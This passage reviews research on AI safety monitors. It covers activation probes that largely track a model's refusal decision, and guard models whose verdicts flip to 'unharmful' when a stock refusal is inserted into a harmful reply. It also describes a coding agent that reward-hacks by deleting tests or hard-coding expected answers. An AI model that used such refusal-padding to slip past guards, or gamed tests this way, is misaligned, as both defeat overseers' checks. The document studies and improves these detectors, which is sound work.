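Mishra and colleagues tested this with 38 activation probes and 15 models of up to 32 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2. They counted each combination of method, training set and position as a separate probe. A good harm detector will also predict refusals fairly well, since models refuse harmful requests more often, which complicates the test. Even among harmful requests, a TF-IDF classifier, which uses weighted counts of words and word pairs but no model activations, still tended to score the requests a model refused above those it answered.

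Their solution was to use requests on which two models disagree. Take models A and B and keep only the requests that exactly one of them refused. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's probe for predicting A's refusals on these requests, and π_BA the AUROC of B's probe for predicting B's refusals. The disagreement statistic is:

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

For example, suppose the models disagree on four requests:

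| Request | Refused by | Score from A's probe | Score from B's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A refused requests 1 and 2 and answered 3 and 4, which makes four pairs of one refused and one answered request. A's probe gives the refused request the higher score in three of them, so π_AB is 0.75. B's probe also gets three of its four pairs right, so π_BA is 0.75 and Π is 0.5. If both probes measured only how harmful each request is, they would give the same scores. The request B refused would then have the higher score in only one of B's four pairs, so π_BA would be 0.25 and Π would be zero.

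Any score that the two models share gives exactly zero, and a probe that perfectly predicted its own model's refusals would give 1, though this isn't achievable in practice. For reference, Mishra and colleagues used the probability that the model's first word is a typical refusal opener such as "Sorry", which gave about 0.45 to 0.49. A zero doesn't prove that a probe detects harm, because a probe that detected a plan to refuse would also score zero if all the models had that plan for the same requests.

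The first test set had 1,048 requests from sources that the probes hadn't trained on. Latent Guard's median Π across pairs of models was 0.04 when it read activations at the end of the request and 0.23 when it read them just before the reply, with the same 200 training examples. In pairs of harmful requests that an equal number of other models had refused, Latent Guard scored the request its own model refused above the one its model answered 59% of the time at the end of the request and 76% of the time just before the reply. So the recipe's data allow both interpretations, and where the probe reads the activations largely determines which one it learns.

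One harmless request asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama-3-8B answers it, and Latent Guard flags it only at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refuses it, and Latent Guard flags it only just before the reply.

The separation at the end of the request is incomplete. For 6 of the 15 models, Latent Guard still gave higher scores there to the harmless requests that the model mistakenly refused.

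### Detection at a matched false-alarm rate

On 600 held-out requests from the training sources, every activation probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so an ordinary test would not have revealed a problem with either position. Mishra and colleagues therefore built a harder set of 2,248 reworded requests. Of these, 1,712 are harmful requests that were given surface changes such as slang or misspellings, given a persuasive justification, or placed inside a jailbreak. The other 536 are harmless requests that were placed inside a jailbreak or had alarming words added.

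A monitor can always catch more by flagging more. To make the comparison fair, the researchers treated each model's refusals as a monitor and set each probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. The results for Latent Guard are medians over the 15 models:

| | End of the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement statistic on this set | 0.05 | 0.42 |
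| AUROC for harm | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Harmful requests caught | 22.5% | 43.9% |
| Difference from the model's refusals | −10.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Models where the probe clearly caught more | 0 | 12 |
| Models where the probe clearly caught fewer | 13 | 0 |

The models themselves refused a median of 32.1% of the harmful requests. The typical gain is 7.4 points, the median of the 15 differences. Subtracting 32.1% from 43.9% would overstate it at almost 12 points, because those two medians come from different models, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-4B. The thresholds are imprecise because the typical model refused only about 24 harmless requests.

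The position that is more independent of the model's decision detects less. Across all 38 probes, those with a Π of 0.18 or lower all had a median gain of at most 3 points, while those with a Π of 0.25 or higher all gained between 4 and 10 points. The probes aren't independent evidence, since they share training data and methods, and the pattern is weaker among probes at the same position. Following the refusal decision also doesn't guarantee a gain, since the first-word probability had the highest Π of all and caught about as much as the refusals did.

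Just before the reply, Latent Guard was practically interchangeable with a refusal direction computed by an established method, with a median difference of 0.3 points in harmful requests caught. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a probe at this position takes little compute and gives an early estimate of whether the model will refuse, but can't serve as an independent check on the model.

The overall result depends on the mix of requests. When harmful requests came with a persuasive justification, models refused only 4.7% of them. Most probes caught more, and those at the end of the request caught up to 26%. When the requests had surface changes instead, models refused 64.8%, and most probes at the end of the request caught fewer. A monitor specifically for persuasion might therefore still be worth having.

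In the original work, Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of persuasion prompts on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. But when Mishra and colleagues compared the two at the same false-alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 caught more than Latent Guard in every model, by a median of 17.1 points. Llama Guard 3's default threshold probably explains much of the disagreement. Persuasive wording barely changed how well the model ranked requests, but it pushed most of them below that threshold.

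The choice of threshold can make a probe look better than it is. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless requests, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreaks that models had answered. Models refused 4.5% of the harmless reworded requests, but the probe flagged 35% of them.

### Adding more examples labeled for harm

More examples labeled for harm should improve a probe that detects harm just before the reply. Mishra and colleagues trained linear probes on 100, 500 and 2,000 examples per class, labeled by source regardless of how the model replied. As the number of examples grew, the median gain over refusals fell from 8.2 points to 3.2 and then to −2.5, and Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The probe apparently lost its advantage because the extra labels moved it away from the refusal decision. Latent Guard's own method, which only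 averages each group, still gained 7.4 points with 2,000 examples per class, because the main difference between its two averages was still whether the model had refused or answered.

The extra examples helped a linear probe on activations at the end of the request, but only enough to match the model's refusals. With 2,000 examples per class, the probe's AUROC was 0.809. A classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text from a separate model, scored 0.794 on the same data. The TF-IDF classifier scored 0.75 and Latent Guard 0.65. The probe had a clear advantage over the embedding classifier only on requests with a persuasive justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher.

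Probes trained on 500 or 2,000 examples per class also seemed much better than refusals at letting through harmless requests with alarming words, but much of the probes' harmless training data came from benchmarks of this kind of request. With the threshold set on such requests alone, the 2,000-example probes caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the refusals did. At that threshold, however, the linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of the harmless requests inside jailbreaks.

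Many of the reworded requests can be classified correctly from their text. Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, caught 66.8% of the harmful ones at the matched rate and did better than refusals from each of the 15 models. Its developer hasn't disclosed its size or training data, so what Jev does differently is unclear.

### Refusals identified by matching phrases

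All of these comparisons depend on knowing when a model refused. Mishra and colleagues used Latent Guard's rule, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list. *SLDR* (2026) gives a short list of this kind: "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" and "it's important to". With this list, the rule would count a phishing email as a refusal if it told staff that they cannot be paid until they confirm their passwords.

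The opposite mistake, counting a refusal as an answer, matters more here. When a user asked Qwen3-8B for statistics showing that blonde people are less intelligent, it replied that no credible scientific evidence supported this. The reply matched no phrase on Latent Guard's list, so the rule counted it as an answer.

Mishra and colleagues sampled 264 replies to reworded harmful requests from three models and had another language model label them. The rule had counted 135 of these replies as answers, but only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the other 122 were partial or sanitized replies, or refusals in different words. The rule had counted the remaining 129 replies as refusals, and 101 of them were. Most of these mistakes involved requests with a persuasive justification, where only 17 of the 39 replies counted as refusals were real ones, because models often apologized and then helped in part.

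This changes how to interpret the gain just before the reply. Gemma-3-12B refused 32.5% of the harmful requests by the phrase rule. The probe missed 5% of those, losing less than two points, and flagged 24% of the requests that the model had supposedly answered, gaining about 16. If most of these "answers" were disguised refusals, part of the gain came from refusals that the rule had missed. The audit sampled supposed answers in general, not specifically the ones the probe flagged. Mishra and colleagues also read the openings of 12 flagged replies, and three or four complied outright. Relabeling the full replies would show how much of the gain remains.

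The errors can't explain the contrast between the two positions, because both used the same refusal labels. But the errors made some models impossible to compare. OLMoE-1B-7B often began helpful answers with "As an AI", which was on the list of refusal phrases, and Qwen2.5-3B often refused by changing the subject. The researchers left both models out of the median disagreement statistics.

Other checks of phrase matching have had very different results. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compares it with human labels on replies to 50 harmful instructions. Phrase matching never mistook an answer for a refusal, but it found only 36% of the refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a human study in which phrase matching nearly matched annotators' judgments on XSTest and OKTest. Those two benchmarks measure mistaken refusals of harmless requests, so the result is little evidence of how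 well phrase matching labels the evasive replies that models give to harmful ones.

Some disagreement is about what counts as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a judge model with written rules for borderline cases. Under its rules, a reply that stays on topic but leaves out the dangerous details is a refusal, and a request for clarification after a harmless but incomplete prompt is ambiguous. Mishra and colleagues' audit has a separate category for partial replies.

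When developers select harmful examples by searching the model's responses for stock apologies, they leave out requests that the model refused with different wording. A probe trained on the remaining examples could then learn to predict the apology.

### Training without the refusal filter

Removing the refusal filter barely changed Latent Guard's results, which suggests that the filter is not what ruins the data. With 100 examples per class from the curated set, which was chosen without regard to the model's replies, Latent Guard's AUROC at the end of the request was 0.628, compared with 0.625 for the original recipe without its later additions. Π was 0.05 with either training set. Just before the reply, where the probe follows the refusal decision most closely, Π was 0.42 with either set. For a variant that standardizes the activations, the filter improved AUROC by 0.014.

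The filter had little effect because it had almost nothing to remove. The median model refused 94% of the harmful held-out requests from the curated sources and 1% of the harmless ones. Suppose a model with those rates receives 100 unfiltered requests of each kind. A probe that perfectly predicted its refusals would correctly classify 94 of the harmful requests and 99 of the harmless ones, so its accuracy at detecting harm would be 96.5%. Harm and refusal are therefore nearly as hard to tell apart without the filter as with it. The selection had already happened in the choice of benchmarks, which were full of requests that models readily refuse.

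In Zhao and colleagues' original recipe, the pool that supplied the 100 harmful examples also included harmful requests that the model had answered. Including them could have helped, but it changed AUROC by at most 0.006. The models answered so few requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench that, for 14 of the 15 models, at least 95% of the harmful examples were still ones the model had refused.

The curated set also had more varied sources, including less obvious kinds of harm and harmless requests that sound harmful, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. For a linear probe just before the reply, Π fell from 0.35 with the original recipe to 0.25 with the curated set, so either the filter or the sources had some effect there. The way the researchers fitted the probe mattered at least as much. With stronger regularization, which limits how far the weights can adapt to individual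 examples, Π was 0.44 on the same curated data.

Models do answer some harmful requests, and wording makes a large difference to whether they do. Karne rewrote the 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness, and Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of them when the wording was blunt and 340 when it was indirect. Karne also built a version of Latent Guard from 100 harmful and 100 harmless WildGuardMix prompts, and doesn't describe filtering them by refusal. This version still caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 24% of those it answered. Karne's explanation is that blunt wording makes a model more likely to refuse a request and a monitor more likely to flag it. Mishra and colleagues think this explanation fits probes at the end of the request well, but they attribute the blind spot just before the reply to the refusal decision itself.

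## Refusals as the standard example of a safe response

Guard models that score replies need examples of both safe and harmful replies to the same kinds of harmful request. Developers get the safe replies from safety-trained models, which refuse most such requests, and the harmful ones from less restricted models. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) argue that this method leaves out replies that contain a refusal but also give harmful help. A guard trained without them could learn the shortcut from the 1,000-reply example and classify any reply that contains a refusal as safe.

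### The construction of WildGuardMix

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes WildGuardMix, the dataset for the guard model WildGuard. Its training set has 86,759 items, of which 37,976 are pairs of prompt and reply and the rest are prompts alone. The researchers produced most of the pairs by sending prompts to eight models with an added instruction to either refuse or comply. Five were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and three were Dolphin models, which rarely refuse. The researchers needed the instruction to comply because the models often refused even harmless prompts.

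GPT-4 then labeled the replies for refusal and harm, and the team reclassified those that didn't match the instruction. This explains why *GLiGuard* disagrees with Ghosh and colleagues about whether people labeled the data. Human annotators labeled the test set but checked only a sample of 500 training replies. They agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the refusal labels and 82% of the labels for harmful replies.

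The team kept one refusal and one compliant reply for each of 17,821 prompts, including 10,551 harmful ones. This pairing prevents a guard from predicting the label from the prompt alone, which was possible in many lie-detection datasets and was their weakness. But it also makes refusal the most obvious difference between the two replies to a harmful prompt.

An early version of Rao and colleagues' classifier often mislabeled mixed replies, which give a warning and then help, so they had GPT-4 write more of them. But the new examples answered harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, such as questions with violent figures of speech. A guard could learn from them that a warning doesn't make a reply a refusal, but not that harmful help may follow a warning.

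### What the audit counted

Feng and colleagues counted the labels on replies to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, the training set of a guard called GuardReasoner:

| Labels on the reply | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Not a refusal, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Not a refusal, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
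| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

None of the refusals in WildGuardMix has the label "harmful", and only 0.58% of those in GR-Train do. A rule that labeled every non-refusal harmful would be right for 89% of the replies in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

The two counts aren't independent. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built GR-Train from four datasets, and its 127,544 samples include all 86,759 items in WildGuard's training set. GPT-4o wrote a chain of reasoning for each sample to justify its label. Before counting, Feng and colleagues discarded samples whose reasoning contradicted the label. A refusal labeled "harmful" seems especially likely to produce such a contradiction, so the filter may have removed some of the cases they were looking for.

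A more serious problem is that the audit counts refusal labels, not refusal wording. Rao and colleagues told their test-set annotators not to label a reply as a refusal if it refuses and then answers anyway, or if it answers with a disclaimer. If GPT-4 applied the same definition to the training set, the payroll email would be one of the 8,341 harmful replies in the bottom row. Their published GPT-4 prompt also has the model judge harmfulness only for replies that don't refuse. If they used that prompt for the training labels, the zero in the table is partly a matter of definition.

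The definition could also hide real harm. Under the annotators' instructions, a reply that completes some requested tasks and declines others counts as a refusal. If one of the completed tasks was harmful, the reply could be both a refusal and harmful, but the published prompt would not have GPT-4 look for the harm. Searching the 8,341 harmful replies for common refusal phrases would give a better idea of how rare the combination is, but Feng and colleagues don't report doing this.

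### Adding a refusal to a harmful reply

The experiments on finished guards are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on how anyone defined a refusal. Feng and colleagues took the 282 harmful replies in WildGuard's test set and inserted a short stock refusal, leaving the harmful content as it was. They did this with three different refusals, and also with three control sentences, one of them an unrelated fact about geography. The table gives the share of harmful replies for which at least one of the three sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful:

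| Guard | Training data | Refusal text | Control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
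| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard originally caught 67% of the harmful replies. Someone who could try all three refusals would reduce that to about 30%. One of the refusals had as much effect alone as all three together, so counting the best of three attempts doesn't exaggerate the result for WildGuard.

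The same procedure also changed WildGuard's verdict on 55% of the harmful replies in the Aegis 2.0 test set. The effect persisted when Feng and colleagues moved the inserted text to other places in the reply, but its size depended on the position. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the share of harmful replies in that test set whose verdict changed ranged from 8% to 39%.

The guards seem to respond to the meaning of a refusal, not just to particular words. WildGuard's verdict changed more often as the inserted text came closer to a complete refusal, and a fragment that wasn't a refusal by itself had no effect. Tasawong and colleagues found a different bias in WildGuard, which came from individual keywords.

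Five of the guards also report whether a reply is a refusal. In 62% of the cases where an inserted refusal changed WildGuard's verdict on harm, it also changed the refusal label from "no" to "yes". WildGuard's output format may explain these cases. It outputs the refusal label before the label for a harmful reply, and in the audited training data a "yes" for refusal is always followed by a "no" for harm, so a mistaken refusal label leads almost automatically to a mistaken harm label. In the other 38% of cases, WildGuard didn't label the reply a refusal but still labeled it unharmful. Qwen3Guard 8B did the same in 81% of cases.

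### Whether the training data explain the differences

Feng and colleagues say the results are consistent with their audit, and they contrast the audited datasets with Aegis 2.0. The 5,200 safe replies that Ghosh and colleagues added to Aegis 2.0 include more than plain refusals. They told Gemma-2-27B to use several strategies, such as offering a different kind of help, explaining the possible consequences or steering the conversation to a safer topic. Both guards trained on this data or a derivative of it were barely more sensitive to refusals than to control text.

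However, the guards also differ in other ways. WildGuard is a fine-tuned Mistral model, while GuardReasoner 8B started from Llama 3.1 8B. Ghosh and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, but they trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Liu and colleagues retrained the whole model. Size matters too, since GuardReasoner 1B was more vulnerable than GuardReasoner 8B despite having the same training data. The smaller model also did worse on average in the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families, by about seven points in each. Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B came close to the two Aegis 2.0 guards, but nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows whether their training data resemble Aegis 2.0.

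The choice of test sentences may have exaggerated the contrast. Feng and colleagues based the three refusals on the most frequent ones in WildGuardMix, so very similar wording appeared many times in WildGuard's training data. Gemma may have worded the refusals in Aegis 2.0 differently, and guards trained on them might be vulnerable to that wording instead. Feng and colleagues tried three more refusals, which changed between 7% and 38% of WildGuard's verdicts, but they don't report how these affected the Aegis 2.0 guards.

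It is also unclear why more safe replies would help, since they don't supply the missing harmful replies with refusal wording, but they could help indirectly. In WildGuardMix, 82% of the unharmful replies to harmful prompts are refusals, so a guard can classify most of them correctly by recognizing refusals. If many safe replies explain or redirect instead, the guard has to use their content. It may then also use the content of replies that contain a refusal, although recognizing the refusal would still be enough on the training data.

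It is also possible that Aegis 2.0 already contains some of the missing cases. Its other replies came from Mistral-7B-v0.1, which was not instructed to refuse or comply and may sometimes have hedged before helping. Feng and colleagues give no count for Aegis 2.0, whose labels cover safety but not refusal.

A fairer comparison could use two guards that Ghosh and colleagues had already trained from the same model, one with the 5,200 replies and one without. The added replies raised F1 for harmful replies from 0.847 to 0.883 on XSTest, but lowered it from 0.771 to 0.757 on WildGuard's test set and from 0.876 to 0.866 on their own test set. These scores are weak evidence about the shortcut, because none of the tests inserted refusals into harmful replies. Running Feng and colleagues' test on both guards would show directly whether the added replies make a guard less vulnerable.

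Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained another useful pair of guards from Llama 3.1 8B, one on WildGuardMix and one on Aegis 2.0, with reasoning from the same teacher model. The guards had similar average F1 scores for harmful replies, 0.836 and 0.852, but Sreedhar and colleagues didn't test them with inserted refusals. Comparing them on such a test would rule out the base model and training method as explanations for any difference. It couldn't isolate the effect of the missing combination, because the datasets also have different prompts, reply models and labelers.

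The most direct experiment would be to add harmful replies with refusal wording to WildGuardMix and retrain WildGuard. Feng and colleagues retrained none of the guards in their comparison. Retraining would take little compute, since Rao and colleagues trained the original in about five hours on four GPUs. There is good evidence that WildGuard relies on refusals when it judges harm, but until someone runs this experiment, the evidence that it does so because WildGuardMix lacks such replies is only suggestive. The evidence that the added replies protect the Aegis 2.0 guards is weaker still.

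### Component masking

Feng and colleagues instead tried to repair the guards by switching off some of their internal parts. They worked with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and individual neurons. The method, which they adapted from earlier work called SafeSeek, leaves the guard's weights frozen and learns an on-off switch for each part. It minimizes a sum of three terms:

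L = 10 × L_correct(kept parts) + 1 × L_shortcut(removed parts) + 10 × L_size(removed parts)

The first term is small when the kept parts reproduce the guard's normal output on ordinary examples. The second is small when the removed parts, used without the kept ones, reproduce the mistaken "unharmful" verdicts. The third penalizes removing many parts. For most guards, the training data was 300 harmful replies whose verdict changed when a refusal was inserted, plus 75 ordinary refusals and 75 compliant replies. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning, so for its two versions the team contrasted a refusal that changed the verdict with one that didn't. After training, the team permanently set the weights of the removed parts to zero.

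They applied the repair to seven guards, leaving out the two Aegis 2.0 guards because these had little to repair. On WildGuard's test set, the average share of harmful replies with a changed verdict fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. For the WildGuard model itself, the share fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The two GuardReasoner models improved less, with their shares falling to 11.70% and 8.51%. The average F1 for harmful replies hardly changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%. The repair also worked on two other test sets. With one small exception, it worked when the refusal was inserted in a different place from the one used to learn the switches.

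A guard could also become harder to fool just by flagging more replies. This seems to partly explain the result for Llama Guard 3 1B, whose recall rose from 64% to 77% while its F1 fell slightly, which implies that its false-positive rate doubled from about 6% to 12%. But flagging more replies can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3Guard 0.6B flagged about the same number before and after the repair, and its share of changed verdicts still fell from 8.87% to 0.35%.

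The tests of the repaired guards used the same three refusals as the training of the switches. The published results therefore show that the repair generalizes to new replies, datasets and positions, but not to new wording. Natural refusals vary a good deal in wording. In Mishra and colleagues' audit, probably few of the replies that apologized and then partly helped contained these exact sentences.

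Developers also use these guards to measure how often a model refuses, so a repair that left a guard unable to recognize refusals would be of limited use. For the five guards that label refusals, the average F1 for recognizing them went from 87.1% to 86.6%, and the share of real refusals recognized went from 98.9% to 96.9%. The share of harmful replies mislabeled as refusals after the insertion fell from 25.3% to 7.7%. If a guard used exactly the same parts to recognize refusals and to label harmful content as safe, switching those parts off should have affected both equally. Feng and colleagues conclude that the two are partly separable. Because the training included real refusals as examples to preserve, the result shows that the two can be separated, but not that they would be separate without such training.

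The separation also depends on which parts the method can switch off. When Feng and colleagues let it switch off only attention heads in WildGuard, inserted refusals still changed the verdict on 16% of the harmful replies. When they let it switch off only neurons, that figure fell to zero, but WildGuard then caught only 30% of harmful replies even without an inserted refusal, down from 67% before the repair.

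## Filters that decide which cases get a label

In WildGuardMix, GPT-4 may never have checked for harm in replies it had already classed as refusals. In many datasets, an early decision like this settles the label. Developers may send only some cases to a judge and record the rest as harmless. They may count misbehavior only when it succeeds, or discard cases that a judge finds ambiguous.

These filters save money or remove doubtful labels, but they can also leave a classifier with no labeled examples of a whole kind of misbehavior. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct evidence of this in *HACKTRACE*, because they labeled the same coding-agent runs in several ways and trained detectors on each set of labels.

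### 173,561 runs of a coding agent

The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-8B, gets a programming-contest problem and a file of visible tests. It has up to three turns to write a solution that passes them. The agent can edit the test file in some runs but only read it in others. The researchers also check each solution against 12 hidden tests. A shortcut here is an attempt to pass the visible tests without solving the problem, for example by deleting a test, printing the expected answers (hard-coding) or adding a special case for the visible inputs.

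The system prompt included an instruction to pass the tests "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and, when the tests were read-only, a statement that printing the expected answers counted as success. With a neutral prompt, the agent took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 read-only runs. All runs with the same kind of test file had the same prompt, so a detector can't predict the label from the instructions, which it could do in many lie-detection datasets.

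OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each run's final files and test results showed a shortcut, and Jiang and colleagues derived two labels from its judgments. The attempt label is positive whenever the files show a shortcut. The success label also requires that the run passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Test results alone wouldn't be enough to identify a shortcut, since 8,354 read-only runs passed the visible tests with honest but wrong solutions.

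| | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 71,817 | 101,744 |
| Attempted shortcuts | 13,481 | 20,792 |
| Attempts found by the first screen | 9,370 | 16,490 |
| Successful exploits | 627 | 16,424 |

Several detectors use the agent's activations. The pooled probes are linear probes on activations averaged over the agent's last turn or taken from its final token. The top-token probe scores every token and averages the eight highest scores. The second-pass probes run the finished files through the model again. The self-report probe also does this, but adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", then uses the activations at the end. Other detectors use only the text of the files.

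### Comparing runs on the same problem

Agents take shortcuts much more often on some problems than on others, so a detector can score well without recognizing shortcuts. Suppose an agent cheats in nine of ten runs on a hard problem and one of ten on an easy one. A detector that scores every run on the hard problem 1 and every run on the easy problem 0 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, even though it can't tell a dishonest run from an honest one on either problem.

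Jiang and colleagues therefore use within-problem AUROC. They calculate the AUROC separately for each problem that has both positive and negative runs, then take the average:

within-problem AUROC = (AUROC on problem 1 + … + AUROC on problem N) / N

The detector in the example scores 0.5 on each problem, so its average is also 0.5. In the selection formula, a log ratio that depends only on the problem adds the same amount to the score of every run on that problem, so it doesn't change how those runs rank against each other.

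Measuring AUROC within each problem can lower it substantially. CodeBERT, a small language model for code, was trained on the success label and had an ordinary AUROC of 0.929 for detecting successful exploits on editable tests, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.737.

Runs on the same problem can still differ in ways unrelated to cheating. On read-only tests, most shortcuts passed the visible tests and most honest runs failed them, so the test result alone gave a within-problem AUROC of 0.742. When Jiang and colleagues compared only runs that had passed, the detectors that read activations still scored at least 0.993 on read-only tests. Within-problem AUROC also gives a problem with one positive run as much weight as a problem with hundreds. It leaves out problems where every run has the same label, so it covers only 239 of the 315 test problems.

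### Judging only the runs that pass a screen

At first, GPT-5.4 judged only runs that had passed or changed the visible tests and had a solution of at least 20 characters. Jiang and colleagues recorded all the others as having no shortcut. When they went back to the unjudged runs, they found 8,413 more shortcut attempts, about a quarter of the final 34,273. The filter had seemed reasonable because an agent that neither passed nor changed the tests would have gained little from cheating.

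About half of the missed attempts were read-only runs in which the agent hard-coded or special-cased the answers and still failed. In most of the others, the agent emptied or gutted the test file and wrote no solution. These runs changed the tests, but the minimum length excluded them. GPT-5.4 later judged all 4,292 runs of this kind and found shortcuts in 95.5%. A random sample of 901 contained five attempts, so the 36,661 runs that remain unjudged probably contain about 200 more.

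If the screen always excludes a certain kind of run, the false-negative rate b(x) in the formula for labeling errors is 1 for that kind, and none of those runs are labeled positive, however common shortcuts are among them. Verification bias would have the same effect if doctors recorded every patient without a biopsy as healthy. For runs that emptied the test file and had no solution, b(x) was practically 1. For shortcuts on read-only tests, it averaged about 0.21, because GPT-5.4 had judged nearly all of the shortcuts that passed.

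The detectors trained on the screened labels failed roughly as expected from these rates. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the detectors ranked runs with emptied test files above honest failures. The pooled probes had an AUROC of 0.16 and the self-report probe 0.20, so both usually ranked the shortcut below the honest run. The top-token probe did much better, at 0.80. It reached 0.993 on failed read-only attempts, even though these were labeled harmless in its training data, probably because failed hard-coding looks much like successful hard-coding, which was labeled correctly. The pooled probes lost some accuracy on read-only tests, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that these probes had partly learned to detect whether a run passed.

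Discarding the unjudged runs would have avoided these false labels but introduced a selection effect. On read-only tests, the screen sent 79% of the shortcuts and 31% of the honest runs to GPT-5.4, so the average ratio in the selection formula would have been about 2.6. The share of shortcuts in the data would have risen from 20% to 40%. A detector that couldn't see the test results might then have learned to treat any feature associated with passing as a sign of a shortcut.

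Even the fact that someone had judged a run was informative. One of the simplest detectors compares the test file before and after the run, so it should be useless when that file is read-only. An early version that also had a feature present only for judged runs scored 0.883 on read-only tests, and Jiang and colleagues discarded it.

### Attempted shortcuts and successful exploits

The success label marks failed attempts at a shortcut as negatives. An agent that deletes one test but still fails another gets the same label as an agent that made an honest mistake. In the labeling formula, b(x) is then the probability that a shortcut with features x doesn't meet the definition of success, usually because the run didn't pass the visible tests. It averaged 95% on editable tests and 21% on read-only tests.

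The table gives within-problem AUROCs on editable tests:

| Detector | Finding attempts, trained on attempts | Finding attempts, trained on successes | Finding successes, trained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probes | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| Top-token probe | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Second-pass probes | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 |
| Self-report probe | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |
| Features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.246 | 0.833 |
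| Weighted word counts | 0.946 | 0.331 | 0.789 |
| CodeBERT | 0.981 | 0.252 | 0.737 |

The activation-based detectors trained on successes scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at finding attempts, compared with 0.962 to 0.998 after training on attempts. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector usually ranks the positive example below the negative one. A detector can do this and still be very good at finding successes. Suppose that one problem has six runs:

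| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Successful exploit | 0.9 |
| Honest run | 0.5 |
| Honest run | 0.4 |
| Failed attempt | 0.3 |
| Failed attempt | 0.2 |
| Failed attempt | 0.1 |

The successful exploit scores higher than all five other runs, so the AUROC for successes is 1. For attempts, there are four positives and two negatives, which makes eight pairs. The successful exploit scores higher than both negatives, but the three failed attempts score lower than both, so the positive ranks higher in only two of the eight pairs and the AUROC is 0.25.

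Honest runs could outscore failed attempts because they look more like successes. A complete, honest solution may resemble an exploit that passed more than an emptied test file does. Jiang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained probes only to predict whether a run would pass. Those probes also ranked attempts below honest runs, with AUROCs of 0.35 for pooled probes and 0.13 for the self-report version. But the test result can't be the whole explanation, because the self-report probe trained on successes ranked attempts below honest runs even when all the runs had failed, with an AUROC of 0.16. It may have relied on signs that usually accompany a pass, such as a finished solution.

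There is another possible explanation for the reversal. Almost 98% of the successes in the training data came from read-only runs, where the agent couldn't edit the tests, so the detectors saw few successful exploits that involved test tampering. To check this, Jiang and colleagues retrained two detectors on editable-test runs alone:

| Training labels, editable tests only | Pooled probes | Self-report probe |
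|---|---|---|
| All 11,003 attempts positive | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| 294 attempts positive | 0.941 | 0.990 |
| 294 successes positive | 0.435 | 0.177 |
| 294 successes positive, failed attempts removed | 0.509 | 0.648 |

The reversal persisted, and the number of positives doesn't explain it either, because 294 positives were enough when they were ordinary attempts. Removing the failed attempts from the training data helped the self-report probe a lot and the pooled probes a little. This fits the earlier argument that mislabeling a group of examples is worse than deleting it, but it also shows that deletion can be seriously harmful.

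The choice of label mattered much less on read-only tests. When Jiang and colleagues compared failed attempts with honest failures, training on the attempt label instead of the success label raised the pooled probes from 0.840 to 0.990, the self-report probe from 0.948 to 0.995 and the top-token probe only from 0.992 to 0.997. Most shortcuts succeed on read-only tests, so the success label mislabels far fewer of them. The researchers therefore call success an unreliable substitute for the attempt label, though one that sometimes works.

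The effect went in the same direction for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on editable tests. Detectors trained on successes scored 0.45 to 0.70 at finding attempts, and those trained on attempts scored 0.84 to 0.995. Most of the detectors trained on successes scored close to chance, so the strong reversal may be specific to Qwen.

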